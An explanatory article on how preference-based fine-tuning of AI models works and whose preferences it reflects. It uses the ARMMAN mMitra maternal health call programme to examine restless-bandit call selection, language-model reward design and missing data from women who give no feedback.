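# Whose preferences count when AI is aligned for people who never give feedback

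## How does preference-based fine-tuning work, and who supplies the preferences?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts an AI model after its initial training. Someone compares two of the model's outputs and marks the better one, and developers then train the model to favour outputs of that kind. Companies use the technique to turn a raw language model, which only continues text in a likely way, into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. It is a main tool of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want.

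The phrase "as people want" doesn't specify which people. Health services and aid organisations use AI models to answer patients' questions, advise health workers and choose who gets a visit or a phone call. Programme designers, medical experts, paid annotators or other AI models usually judge which outputs are good. The beneficiaries (the people a programme exists to help) seldom do, and many never see the system.

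### From a comparison to a trained model

The best-known form of preference-based fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Suppose a pregnant woman tells a clinic's chatbot that she has had a headache for two days. The model drafts two answers. Answer A tells her to rest and drink water. Answer B asks whether her vision has blurred and tells her to see a nurse today. An annotator, a person who compares or rates outputs to produce training data, reads both and picks B. The developers record the message, the chosen answer and the rejected one as a single data point.

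Once developers have thousands of these, they train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single number. They need a rule that connects the numbers to the choices, and a popular one is the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it as follows, where $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the reward:

$$P(B \succ A \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,B)-r(x,A))}}$$

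The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If B has a reward of 3 and A a reward of 2, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about a 73% chance that an annotator prefers B. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

A 73% chance of preferring B can mean that every annotator leans towards B but wavers a little, or that 73 annotators in a hundred are sure of B while 27 are just as sure of A. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases. If the 27 are the ones who know how hard it is to reach a nurse from a remote village, the single number doesn't show that.

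In the last step the chatbot itself goes back into training. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot towards higher scores. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward answers unlike any that annotators saw, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. During this step, the reward model scores every answer in place of the human annotators, whoever wrote the prompt.

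Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They start from a known result. Take any reward function, that is, any formula that gives each answer a number. The model that maximises the expression above gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for $r$ shows that an answer's reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of its new probability over its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses nothing but the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as possible:

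$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The winning answer is $y_w$, the losing one is $y_l$, and $D$ is the set of comparisons. As before, $\sigma$ is the curve $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns a gap into a probability. Training widens the gap between how much more likely the winning answer has become since training began, measured as a ratio, and the same figure for the losing answer. At the start both ratios are 1, so the implied chance of preferring the winner is 50%. Each update then raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with the biggest steps on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as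 well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation, and it was much simpler to run.

Both methods average over $D$, so a woman whose choices are not in $D$ adds nothing to that average. The chatbot will still answer her, by extrapolating from what other people chose.

### Where a preference can enter

In a hypothetical text-message service for pregnant women, everyone from its funders to the people who read the messages may have wishes about what the messages should say.

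| Who | What they decide | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Which results to pay for, such as more births in clinics | Through the goals that the programme designer may choose from |
| Programme designer (NGO managers, officials) | Whom to serve, and what to advise when the nearest clinic is full | Through written goals and policies |
| Developer | Which model and prompts to use, what to tell annotators, how to settle disagreements | Through the make-up of the data and the training settings |
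| Annotator, or an LLM judge (a language model doing the same job) | Which of two answers is better | Directly, as the winner and loser in each data point |
| Front-line worker | Whether to pass on, rephrase or ignore an answer | Only if developers collect her corrections |
| Beneficiary | Whether to follow the advice, reply or stop reading | Only if she responds and developers train on her response |

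Developers make several choices that look purely technical but affect whose preferences count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) sorts these choices into four groups: who annotates, what instructions annotators get, how developers check their work, and how developers combine conflicting judgments. A developer who drops annotators for giving too many unexpected answers, or who grades them against her own answer key, makes her own view the standard. Majority voting similarly makes the majority's view the standard for any group in the minority. Developers also rarely say whether annotators extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence, or hold some authority of their own.

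*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers, 50 of which used human feedback to steer large language models. Almost all relied on crowdworkers, who take paid tasks through online platforms. In at least 13, the researchers did part of the work themselves, such as writing seed examples or judging the results. Researchers who do none of this still write the guidelines that crowdworkers follow.

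Even a recorded choice may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. Working with two RLHF data sets, they found that removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A developer's choice of which annotators to keep can therefore change the verdict, regardless of whether beneficiaries would agree with it.

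### People who give no feedback

People usually give a chatbot feedback through text on a screen, so a woman without a phone receives no messages to rate. One who has a phone but cannot read may be unable to compare two written answers, though a spoken service could reach her if someone paid for it. When a family shares a phone, a woman's husband or mother-in-law may read the advice and send the reply, but the log shows a single user, so the developer cannot tell whose feedback it is.

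Infants benefit from vaccination reminders and feeding advice, but someone else always gives feedback for them. Other people give no feedback because they never interact with the system. Some systems allocate a scarce resource. In a maternal health programme in India, for example, software helps choose which mothers health workers will phone. A mother who is not chosen that week has no output to rate, and she may not know that a selection took place.

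Other people start out giving feedback and then give up. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of Stanford course slides, gives the example of an AI assistant that learns from academics' reviews of conference papers. A senior professor with a light teaching load writes 800 words per review, while a postdoc working 60 hours a week writes 400. If the system treats length as a sign of thoroughness, it requests more data from the professor, learns the professor's style and becomes good at helping with it. The postdoc gets poor help, loses interest and supplies even less data. According to the slides, a 10% lead can grow to 40% in 15 rounds, though that figure comes from a simple mathematical model, not from measurements of real reviewers.

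The slides include a proposal to set a minimum number of queries for each group, which would increase the total number of queries. This minimum could bring back the views of women who had stopped using a health chatbot, but it can't help infants, because they can't answer queries.

### Who labelled the data for InstructGPT

InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by applying RLHF to its language model GPT-3, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that the researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. A screening test measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on each. Contractors ranked four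 to nine answers at a time, so one ranking yielded up to 36 pairs. To save money, the researchers usually collected only one contractor's judgment per comparison.

Nineteen contractors answered a survey about themselves. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Countries such as India, Colombia and Zimbabwe had one respondent each. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 of the 19 had at least an undergraduate degree.

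Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* that companies learn from small, similar groups of annotators, predominantly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, while serving a far larger and more varied public. InstructGPT's contractors were also a small, educated group, but they were not predominantly Western. Still, shared nationality is weak evidence that a contractor can represent someone else's preferences. A Bangladeshi graduate who has passed a test of agreement with OpenAI's researchers, and who applies their instructions for pay, is a doubtful stand-in for a Bangladeshi farmworker who cannot read.

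Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model reflected the contractors' preferences and also their own, since they had written the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model, because their prompts made up most of the training material, more than 96% of which was in English. Those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. The researchers noted that customers may want something their end users do not, such as more time spent on a platform. They did not claim that the contractors represented humanity, and they declined to call any of these groups the right source of preferences. They also counted "the broader population who may be directly or indirectly affected" among the stakeholders.

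Their experiments give some support to learning from a small group. A second set of contractors, who had skipped the screening test and produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the first set did. The researchers also split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. Preferences evidently carry over from one freelancer to another, but the second set came from the same two vendors, so the result doesn't show whether preferences also carry over to people who do no online work.

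### Written principles, AI judges and rubrics

In 2025 and 2026, laboratories rely on written principles and other models for much of the judging. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out principles that the company trains its models to follow. As part of its mission to benefit all of humanity, OpenAI wants models "aligned with the needs of users and developers", and it also wants to prevent serious harm to "users or others". The "others" include beneficiaries who never use the system. The company aims to protect them from serious harm, but the document's definition of an aligned model does not mention their needs. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the principles as a public framework for how models should behave. OpenAI has revised them partly in response to public feedback and is investing in more ways to collect it.

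Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. Its model Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, so a model now makes some of the comparisons that contractors made for InstructGPT. The company sought comments on the text from outside experts and asked earlier versions of Claude for input. In its summary, the company defines helpfulness as benefiting users and "operators", the businesses that build on its models.

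Paid annotators remain part of the process. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic reports that it uses crowd workers from data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The paragraph about these workers covers their pay and working conditions but, unlike the InstructGPT paper, does not give their nationalities, ages or education.

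Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that labels from language models and reward models may deviate from what people prefer. They built a variant of DPO that penalises high confidence where the preference signal is weak, and tested it on standard benchmarks and a public health task. The variant handles noisy labels better, but it cannot recover views that are missing from the labels.

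For questions with no single checkable answer, as in much medical advice, researchers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. An LLM judge marks each answer against the list, and the total serves as the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, covers rubrics written by human experts and by language models. The experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria, and a Gemini model as the judge. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then declined. A check with a different judge also showed a gain but was inconclusive, so some of the improvement may be specific to the first judge.

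Expert time is scarce, so some researchers use models to write rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found few human-written rubrics in medicine and used OpenAI models to write them from reference answers. Each question got 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *Rubricon* (2026) applies machine-written rubrics to HealthBench, a collection of health prompts that comes with rubrics by experts. It used the machine-written rubrics to train a Qwen model on 1,204 of the prompts, then tested the model on the other 500 against the experts' rubrics. The model scored higher at every checkpoint than one trained on a rival method's rubrics. A Gemini model marked the answers in both training and testing, and no patient compared two answers at any stage.

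## How do a health programme's priorities become a training signal?

ARMMAN, an Indian NGO, runs mMitra, a phone service for pregnant women and new mothers in poor communities in and around cities such as Mumbai and Pune. Health workers register women at hospitals or at home, and the service sends each woman recorded voice messages of one to two minutes, timed to her stage of pregnancy or her baby's age. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. To keep women listening, health workers make live calls to explain the service, answer questions and change details such as the time of day the messages arrive. Verma, Singh and colleagues report in *SAHELI for Mobile Health Programs in Maternal and Child Care* that about 20,000 women were enrolling each month, while staff could make only 1,000 live calls a week.

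From April 2022, software chose whom to call. Researchers then explored in simulation whether a planner could steer that choice by typing a sentence. They used preference-based fine-tuning to turn such sentences into formulas. Their papers document every step between a planner's priority and a model's training data.

### How the software picks the calls

The software treats choosing which women to phone each week as a restless bandit problem, in which a limited resource can go to only a few of many people, and everyone's state keeps changing. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Each woman is an "arm", and phoning her is like pulling it. The bandit is "restless" because a woman may start or stop listening in weeks when nobody phones her.

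Each week, a woman is either engaged ($s=1$) or not engaged ($s=0$). Her chance of being engaged the next week depends on her current state and on whether she gets a call, which gives four probabilities. A prediction model estimates these from the past behaviour of other women and from her registration details, such as her age, schooling, income and who owns the phone. The system receives a reward of 1 for each week a woman is engaged and 0 for each week she is not. The software looks for the calls that give the highest total reward across all women and future weeks, with later weeks counting for less.

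Finding the best possible schedule for thousands of women takes far too much computation, so the software relies on a shortcut, the Whittle index. Imagine paying the planner a small subsidy, $\lambda$, every time she leaves a particular woman uncalled. The index is the smallest subsidy that makes her indifferent between calling and not calling:

$$W(s)=\inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s,\text{no call})=Q_\lambda(s,\text{call})\}$$

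Here $Q_\lambda$ is the total reward the planner can expect after each choice, including subsidies. A high index means a call would achieve a lot. Each week the software ranks the women by index and lists as many from the top as there are calls to make.

Suppose a health programme can phone one of two women, Asha or Bina, and looks only one week ahead. Asha has an 80% chance of being engaged next week without a call and an 85% chance with one. For Bina the figures are 20% and 50%. A call adds 0.05 to Asha's expected reward and 0.30 to Bina's, so these are their indices, and Bina gets the call. (The full calculation includes later weeks, which raises Bina's index if she tends to keep listening once she has started.) A planner can change who gets called by changing the reward. For example, if the planner decides that women like Asha matter more and multiplies their reward by seven, Asha's index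 becomes 0.35 and she moves ahead of Bina, although a call still raises her chance of engagement by less.

The method works better than simpler ones. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of the project, including a pilot with 23,003 women. Over seven weeks, live calls to women chosen by the bandit reduced the decline in engagement by 32% compared with making no live calls. Calling women in rotation reduced it by 5%, which could easily be chance. The gains are small in absolute terms. In a later group of 5,000 women, the software's calls led to an average of 12 extra seconds of listening per woman over three months, and 39 seconds among the quarter who had listened least beforehand.

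### What counts as engaged

All of this depends on what "engaged" means. The researchers and ARMMAN's experts settled on a simple rule: a woman is engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, put the average message at 115 seconds, so a woman can hang up after about a quarter of it and still count. (The 2026 review gives an average of one minute.)

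The rule is practical because the telephone company already logs how long each call lasts, so ARMMAN can apply it to every woman without asking her anything. But the log records only that someone kept the line open. When the researchers followed up with people who had received a live call a year earlier, 134 remembered it. About half said they had listened more regularly after learning more about the service, and 22% answered "not really". Four answered "Have not asked my wife", so husbands had at least some of the phones.

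The 30-second rule also shapes the software's predictions. In one trial, the researchers compared two ways of training the model that estimates each woman's probabilities. The first optimised for accurate predictions, and the second, decision-focused learning, optimised for predictions that would lead to calls that raise engagement, even if they were less accurate. The researchers used each method to choose 300 calls a week for six weeks in a separate group of 3,000 women. Compared with a third group that got no live calls, the first method prevented about 10% of the decline in engagement and the second about 31%. Anything the rule doesn't measure, such as whether a woman found the message useful, has no influence on the predictions or the calls.

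*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) examines whether listening goes along with better health habits, using a randomised trial with 34,453 women. Interviewers who did not know which group a woman belonged to later asked her up to 23 questions about the topics of the messages. About 31% of the women who had taken a live call said they were still taking calcium after the birth, against 24% of comparable women in the control group (p = 0.04). The figures for iron were 28% and 23% (p = 0.10). Women who had taken a live call were also better able to report their baby's birth weight. With 23 questions, chance alone would produce about one result below 0.05, so this is modest evidence that the calls change behaviour. Interviewers' questions were scored by whether the answer matched the programme's advice, so the trial supports using engagement as a stand-in for following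 that advice. It does not show which women the mothers themselves would call first.

### From a typed command to a reward function

With a reward of $s$, every engaged woman counts equally. ARMMAN's staff sometimes have other priorities, for instance when the service reaches a new region or they want to do more for a disadvantaged group. Someone then has to rewrite the reward function, run simulations, check who gets the calls and adjust the numbers, which takes time and expertise that an NGO may not have.

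Behari and colleagues proposed to hand that work to a language model. In their Decision-Language Model, a planner types a command such as "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution." Google's Gemini Pro receives the command, a list of what ARMMAN records about each woman, and some hints about code. The process then runs in a loop:

1. Gemini writes candidate reward functions as short lines of code.
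2. A reinforcement learning algorithm works out a calling policy for each candidate.
3. A simulation runs each policy and reports how the resulting engagement divides up by age, income, schooling and other traits.
4. Gemini reads those reports, picks the candidate that best fits the command, and uses it as an example when it writes the next batch.

The planner's part ends with the command, which Behari and colleagues describe as the "only human input required".

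The researchers tested the Decision-Language Model on 16 commands. A human wrote a target reward function for each command, and results were scored so that 0 meant calling women at random and 1 meant doing as well as the target. The old rule, which treats all women alike, averaged 0.57, and the Decision-Language Model averaged 0.93. A score of 1 means the model has carried out the command as the target's writer understood it.

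Interpreting the commands already involves guesswork. One command is to give slight preference to women who may be hard to reach for technical reasons. The human target rewards women who use a husband's or family phone. In one run, Gemini first rewarded women who were illiterate, used a husband's phone or wanted evening calls. After the loop, it rewarded those who used a husband's phone and had registered through an NGO, ARMMAN or a health centre. Another command favours "impoverished younger mothers", but its target uses age and illiteracy to identify them, not income.

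The mothers' own wishes appear in the data only in a limited way. At registration, each woman says which language she wants and when she wants calls. Several of the 16 commands use those answers to sort women into groups, for example by favouring those who asked for afternoon calls and registered through an NGO. A woman's stated preference becomes a trait that a planner can reward or ignore, but nothing in the loop collects her view of who should get priority.

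### From 190 commands to 9,500 comparisons

The Decision-Language Model must rerun its simulations for every new command, and this takes longer as the number of women grows. It also relies on a large commercial model, which is awkward for an NGO with sensitive data. Kim and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a smaller open model to write good reward functions directly. Their robust variant of DPO, called DPO-PRO, needed a set of comparisons to learn from, which they built by October 2025.

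The researchers took 190 commands similar to the 16 in the earlier work and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write 20 candidate reward functions for each. They ran every candidate through a simulation of 2,100 women and 210 live calls a week, using probabilities estimated from an ARMMAN study of January 2022. They then drew 50 pairs of candidates per command, or 9,500 pairs in all. Because human annotation would have been costly, they used GPT-4o-mini to judge which candidate in each pair served the command better. They put each question to the model ten times to see how consistent its judgments were, which produced about 95,000 judgments.

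The paper includes one of the judge's tasks, in which the goal is to focus on women with high education. The judge receives the code of two reward functions and the engagement that each produced in the simulation, broken down by group. The first function produced 21.13 points of engagement among graduates and 60.89 among postgraduates, while the second produced 29.36 and 65.93. The judge picks the second, which is a sensible reading of the goal. The prompt does not include the question of whether focusing on educated women is a good idea, and the judge has no information about it.

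Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to compare three training methods: ordinary DPO, an earlier robust variant (DrDPO) and their own. For each command, GPT-4o-mini compared the calls produced by the new model's reward function with those produced by the function in the training data. The win rate is how often it preferred the new model's calls. The researchers also repeated the training with corrupted labels, as if each had a 30% chance of being flipped, so that a pair on which the judge had favoured one function 90% of the time looked like a 66% preference.

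| Training method | Win rate, original labels | Win rate, corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| DrDPO | 40.0% | 54.8% |
| DPO-PRO | 35.3% | 63.9% |

Robustness hurt performance when the labels were left alone and improved it when they were corrupted. Still, it is strange that DPO-PRO did so much better with worse data. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training labels and graded the results, so a high win rate shows agreement with that model more than success by any outside standard.

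The result looks weaker in a later version of the work, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025). This version used a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, and every method now won less than 25% of the judge's comparisons. At the same robustness setting as before, DPO-PRO won 17.7% with the original labels and 14.4% with corrupted ones, while ordinary DPO won 15.4% and 13.8%. The researchers also scored the calls against the human-written targets from the earlier work. DPO-PRO beat ordinary DPO on that measure with both sets of labels, but the Decision-Language Model, running on a newer Gemini, beat them both. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge's labels were "already highly noisy" before being corrupted, and that some added noise may have kept the model from learning accidental patterns.

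### One woman under two reward functions

Both versions print reward functions that the fine-tuned models wrote for the command "Prefer both young and elderly beneficiaries". Consider a 24-year-old who left school after eighth grade, has an income in the 5,001–10,000 bracket and listened to a message this week. In the October version she scores as follows:

| Part of the formula | Ordinary DPO | DPO-PRO |
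|---|---|---|
| Engaged this week | 1 | 1 |
| In one of the two youngest age groups or the oldest | 3 | 3 |
| In one of the three lowest levels of schooling | 2 | 2 |
| In one of the three lowest income groups | 1 | not in the formula |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

The command mentions only age. Kim and colleagues explain that little schooling or a low income can indirectly indicate youth, and that ordinary DPO picked up such links from noisy data. They present DPO-PRO's narrower formula as the more cautious reading. That formula still gives two points for schooling, so a 35-year-old with the same schooling and income as the 24-year-old scores 3 under DPO-PRO and 4 under ordinary DPO, though she is neither young nor elderly. A well-paid graduate of her age scores 1 under both. In the later version, DPO-PRO's formula counts only the two lowest levels of schooling, and the 24-year-old's score drops from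 6 to 4, although neither the command nor her circumstances have changed.

Taken literally, the printed formulas would also not change who gets a call. A call can affect only whether a woman is engaged. If the 24-year-old stops listening, her score falls from 7 to 6 under one formula and from 6 to 5 under the other. The graduate's falls from 1 to 0. Each loses one point, so the bonuses for age, schooling and income cancel out of the Whittle index, and the ranking is the same as with no command. The human-written targets in the earlier work avoid this by multiplying the bonus by $s$, as in the example of Asha. Kim and colleagues may have printed a shorthand for that, but their instructions to the language model require only a reward that is positive and rises with $s$, and a fixed bonus meets both conditions. A planner who saw "3 × youngest" in the code could reasonably believe that young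 women were getting priority when they were not.

### What the robust loss guards against

DPO-PRO starts from the ten verdicts on each pair. Let $q$ be the share that favour function A over function B. Ordinary DPO can train on $q$ as it stands. DPO-PRO assumes that the true share might be somewhat different and trains on the value within a permitted range that makes the model's current answer look worst:

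$$\hat p=\begin{cases}\min\{1,\;q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if the model currently favours B}\\[4pt] \max\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if the model currently favours A}\end{cases}$$

The width of the range depends on $\rho$. Suppose seven verdicts out of ten favour A, so $q=0.7$, and $\rho=0.1$, as in the October experiment. The square root of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3 is about 0.145, so the range runs from 0.555 to 0.845. If the model currently favours B, training uses 0.845 and pushes it harder towards A. If the model already favours A, training uses 0.555, and the push nearly stops once the model slightly prefers A to B. Ordinary DPO would continue until the model's preference for A reached 70%.

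A six-to-four split gives a range from 0.445 to 0.755. Because that range includes 0.5, the safest output for that pair alone is no preference. This caution makes sense when the judge is inconsistent on commands as vague as "prioritize older individuals".

The judge's uncertainty, however, is about what the command means. Kim and colleagues define the true preference as the one "that the user intends the language model to align with", and the user here is whoever typed the command. Suppose the command is to focus on women with high education, but most of the mothers, if asked, would rather put women who cannot read first. An LLM judge that interprets the command correctly will pick the function that does most for educated women, perhaps ten times out of ten. Then $q=1$, the square root is zero and DPO-PRO behaves exactly like ordinary DPO. Raising $\rho$ makes no difference, because it is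 multiplied by the square root. The method therefore offers less protection to people who disagree with a command when the command is clearer.

The corrupted labels in the experiments don't test for such disagreement either. They weaken the judge's preferences on every pair in the same way, whatever the command. If mothers and planners disagreed, their differences would probably run in a consistent direction and concern particular questions, such as whether poverty should matter more than age.

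DPO-PRO can work without an LLM judge. Kim and colleagues note that $q$ can also come from averaging several people's votes, and those people could be mothers. The method would then guard against errors in recording what mothers want, but it would also treat real disagreement among them as noise. If six mothers in ten wanted one rule and four wanted another, the model would learn to be indifferent between the two, even if the four had the most to lose.

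### The researchers' safeguards and the live service

Behari and colleagues tested their system only in simulation. They worked with ARMMAN to keep the commands close to its health experts' goals and to realistic cases in which a group needs extra help. The data were anonymous, came from women who had consented to their collection, and contained nothing on caste or religion, which ARMMAN does not record. Before any real use, they call for field tests, ethical approval and testing in Indian languages. They expect health experts to check which groups benefit and to step in where a command is unclear. They hope the approach could one day draw on the insights of communities as well as experts. Nothing technical prevents this, since a group of mothers could type a command as easily as a manager could.

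The stakes for each woman are also limited. Every enrolled woman gets the same recorded messages whether or not the software selects her, and anyone can request a live call by leaving a free missed call. The researchers intend typed commands only for calls beyond that service. These are good reasons not to describe the work as rationing health care, but they are less reassuring for a woman who doesn't know she can request a call or has to borrow a phone to do it.

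Typed commands do not seem to have reached the live service. Verma and colleagues report in their 2026 review that the deployed system served more than 350,000 mothers before the project ended in summer 2025. Its reward was based only on engagement and counted every woman equally, but the system skipped women who had not listened to any message for six weeks. The review mentions steering by language model only as follow-on research. ARMMAN now also runs Kilkari, a far larger messaging service, with India's health ministry. ARMMAN's *Q4 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026) describes Kilkari's move to the government's upgraded system for tracking pregnancies and births, and refers to mMitra's 3 million women as reached "in previous years".

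Later research has focused on a risk that the first papers left open, that a command may do unintended damage. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, showed that the Decision-Language Model could heavily favour one named group over another, or take benefits away from groups not mentioned in the command. *Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026), which uses experts' plain-language advice to plan health facilities, warns that a reward built purely from stated preferences can distort the programme's purpose. *VORTEX* (2025) offers a remedy in which a language model adjusts the reward step by step while the software still accounts for the programme's original objective, until neither that objective nor the stated preference can improve without worsening the other. In ARMMAN's case, the original objective would be engagement, which the NGO's experts helped to define, and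 the stated preference would come from whoever typed the command. Balancing the two could stop a careless command from wrecking the service, but it would include the mothers' priorities only if mothers helped to set either the objective or the preference.

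## What can a system learn from people who do not answer?

The software in ARMMAN's programme learned from phone logs which women should get a call, and nobody asked the mothers. A woman who never picks up still leaves an entry in the log, a week marked "not engaged", and that entry is the same whether she finds the messages useless or her husband has taken the phone to work.

Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues (2023), in *Public Health Calls for/with AI*, spent six weeks in Mumbai in 2022 studying what led to entries like these. The paper uses invented names for the NGO and the technology company, but the programme is recognisably mMitra, and two of its four authors worked at ARMMAN and Google. The researchers held 24 interviews and two focus groups and observed for about 90 hours. The participants were 32 NGO staff, including the women who make the live calls, and four developers.

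The researchers interviewed no beneficiaries, though they met three while joining field staff on home visits. They explain that ARMMAN had deliberately kept the AI in the background, so mothers dealt only with human callers and never interacted with it. That is a sensible reason in a study of how people work with software, but it makes less sense when the researchers also ask who benefits. The software affected a mother by selecting her or passing her over, whether or not she knew it existed.

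### Why the phone goes unanswered

The live calls were meant for women who didn't listen much, but these women were also hard to reach by live call. Staff agreed that reaching them mattered, but callers got discouraged when nobody picked up. As a compromise, the developers had the model leave out every woman who had never answered a call, assuming her number was dead.

Some of the numbers surely were dead, but staff told Ismail and colleagues many other reasons a woman might not answer. A phone needs some credit to receive even a free call. Networks fail and numbers change. Many women move to their parents' home around the ninth month of pregnancy, and some leave the phone behind to avoid roaming charges. The call centre team's leader estimated that husbands answered roughly 40% of the calls. Women from marginalised backgrounds were more likely to have no phone of their own or no reliable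 signal, so a rule meant to remove dead numbers probably also removed some of the women the programme most wanted to reach.

Other women chose not to answer. Some were on their second or third child and felt they already knew the advice. One husband, a driver, asked for the messages to stop because they disturbed him at work. Another husband was still receiving messages after his wife had died in childbirth.

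A live call could sort these cases out. The caller could move the messages to the evening, correct the due date, ask for another number or switch the service off. A woman whom the model left out therefore lost both encouragement to listen and her best chance to explain why she hadn't been answering.

The developers were considering an automatic call to check whether a number rang before passing it to a caller. ARMMAN had also started asking women to confirm their enrolment with a missed call (ringing a number and hanging up), which showed that the phone worked. Both checks help distinguish a number that doesn't work from a woman who doesn't answer, but neither shows who has the phone during the day.

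### How silence distorts an average

Suppose a programme surveys 1,000 women by phone about when they want their messages. Of these, 700 own a phone and 300 share one.

| | Own a phone | Share a phone | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Want evening calls | 140 (20%) | 270 (90%) | 410 (41%) |
| Answer the survey | 560 (80%) | 60 (20%) | 620 (62%) |
| Answer and want evening calls | 112 | 54 | 166 (27% of those who answer) |

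The survey estimates demand for evening calls at 27%, but the true figure is 41%. A larger survey would not correct this, since 100,000 women with the same habits would also give 27%.

Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that an answer is missing depends on what the answer would have been, even after accounting for everything on record. For example, if a programme doesn't record who owns the phone, its data can't explain why women who want evening calls are less likely to answer.

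If the programme does record ownership, it can repair the estimate by giving more weight to the kind of woman who seldom answers. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{answered}}\frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of women, $y_i$ is 1 if woman $i$ wants evening calls and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is her chance of answering. Each owner who answers counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 women, and each sharer who answers counts as 1/0.2, or 5. The total is 112 × 1.25 + 54 × 5 = 410, which is the true figure. The weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 60 sharers now stand for 300. Changing four sharers' answers would move the result by two percentage points, while changing four owners' answers would move it by half a point.

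The repair also assumes that, within each group, the women who answer want the same things as those who don't, which can easily be false. Suppose the survey calls come at noon. Half of the 30 sharers who are happy with daytime calls answer, but only one in six of the 270 who want evening calls do. That still makes 60 answers and a 20% response rate, yet the weighted estimate is now 36.5%. The programme can't detect the error from its own records, because the response rates are the same as before.

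Those records may be poor. Ismail and colleagues found that hospital staff seldom asked women about income when enrolling them, and instead estimated it from the husband's occupation or their own impression of the family. There is even less data on subscribers to Kilkari, ARMMAN's national service. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (Lalan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) had only their call logs and no demographic details, so it could not have weighted women by who owns the phone.

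Weighting fails for anyone whose chance of answering is zero, because the formula would divide by zero and there is no answer to multiply. Suppose the example also included 200 women without any phone. If none of them wants evening calls, the true share is 410 out of 1,200, or 34%. If all of them do, it is 51%. More phone data cannot narrow that range, and the women might prefer a home visit to any call.

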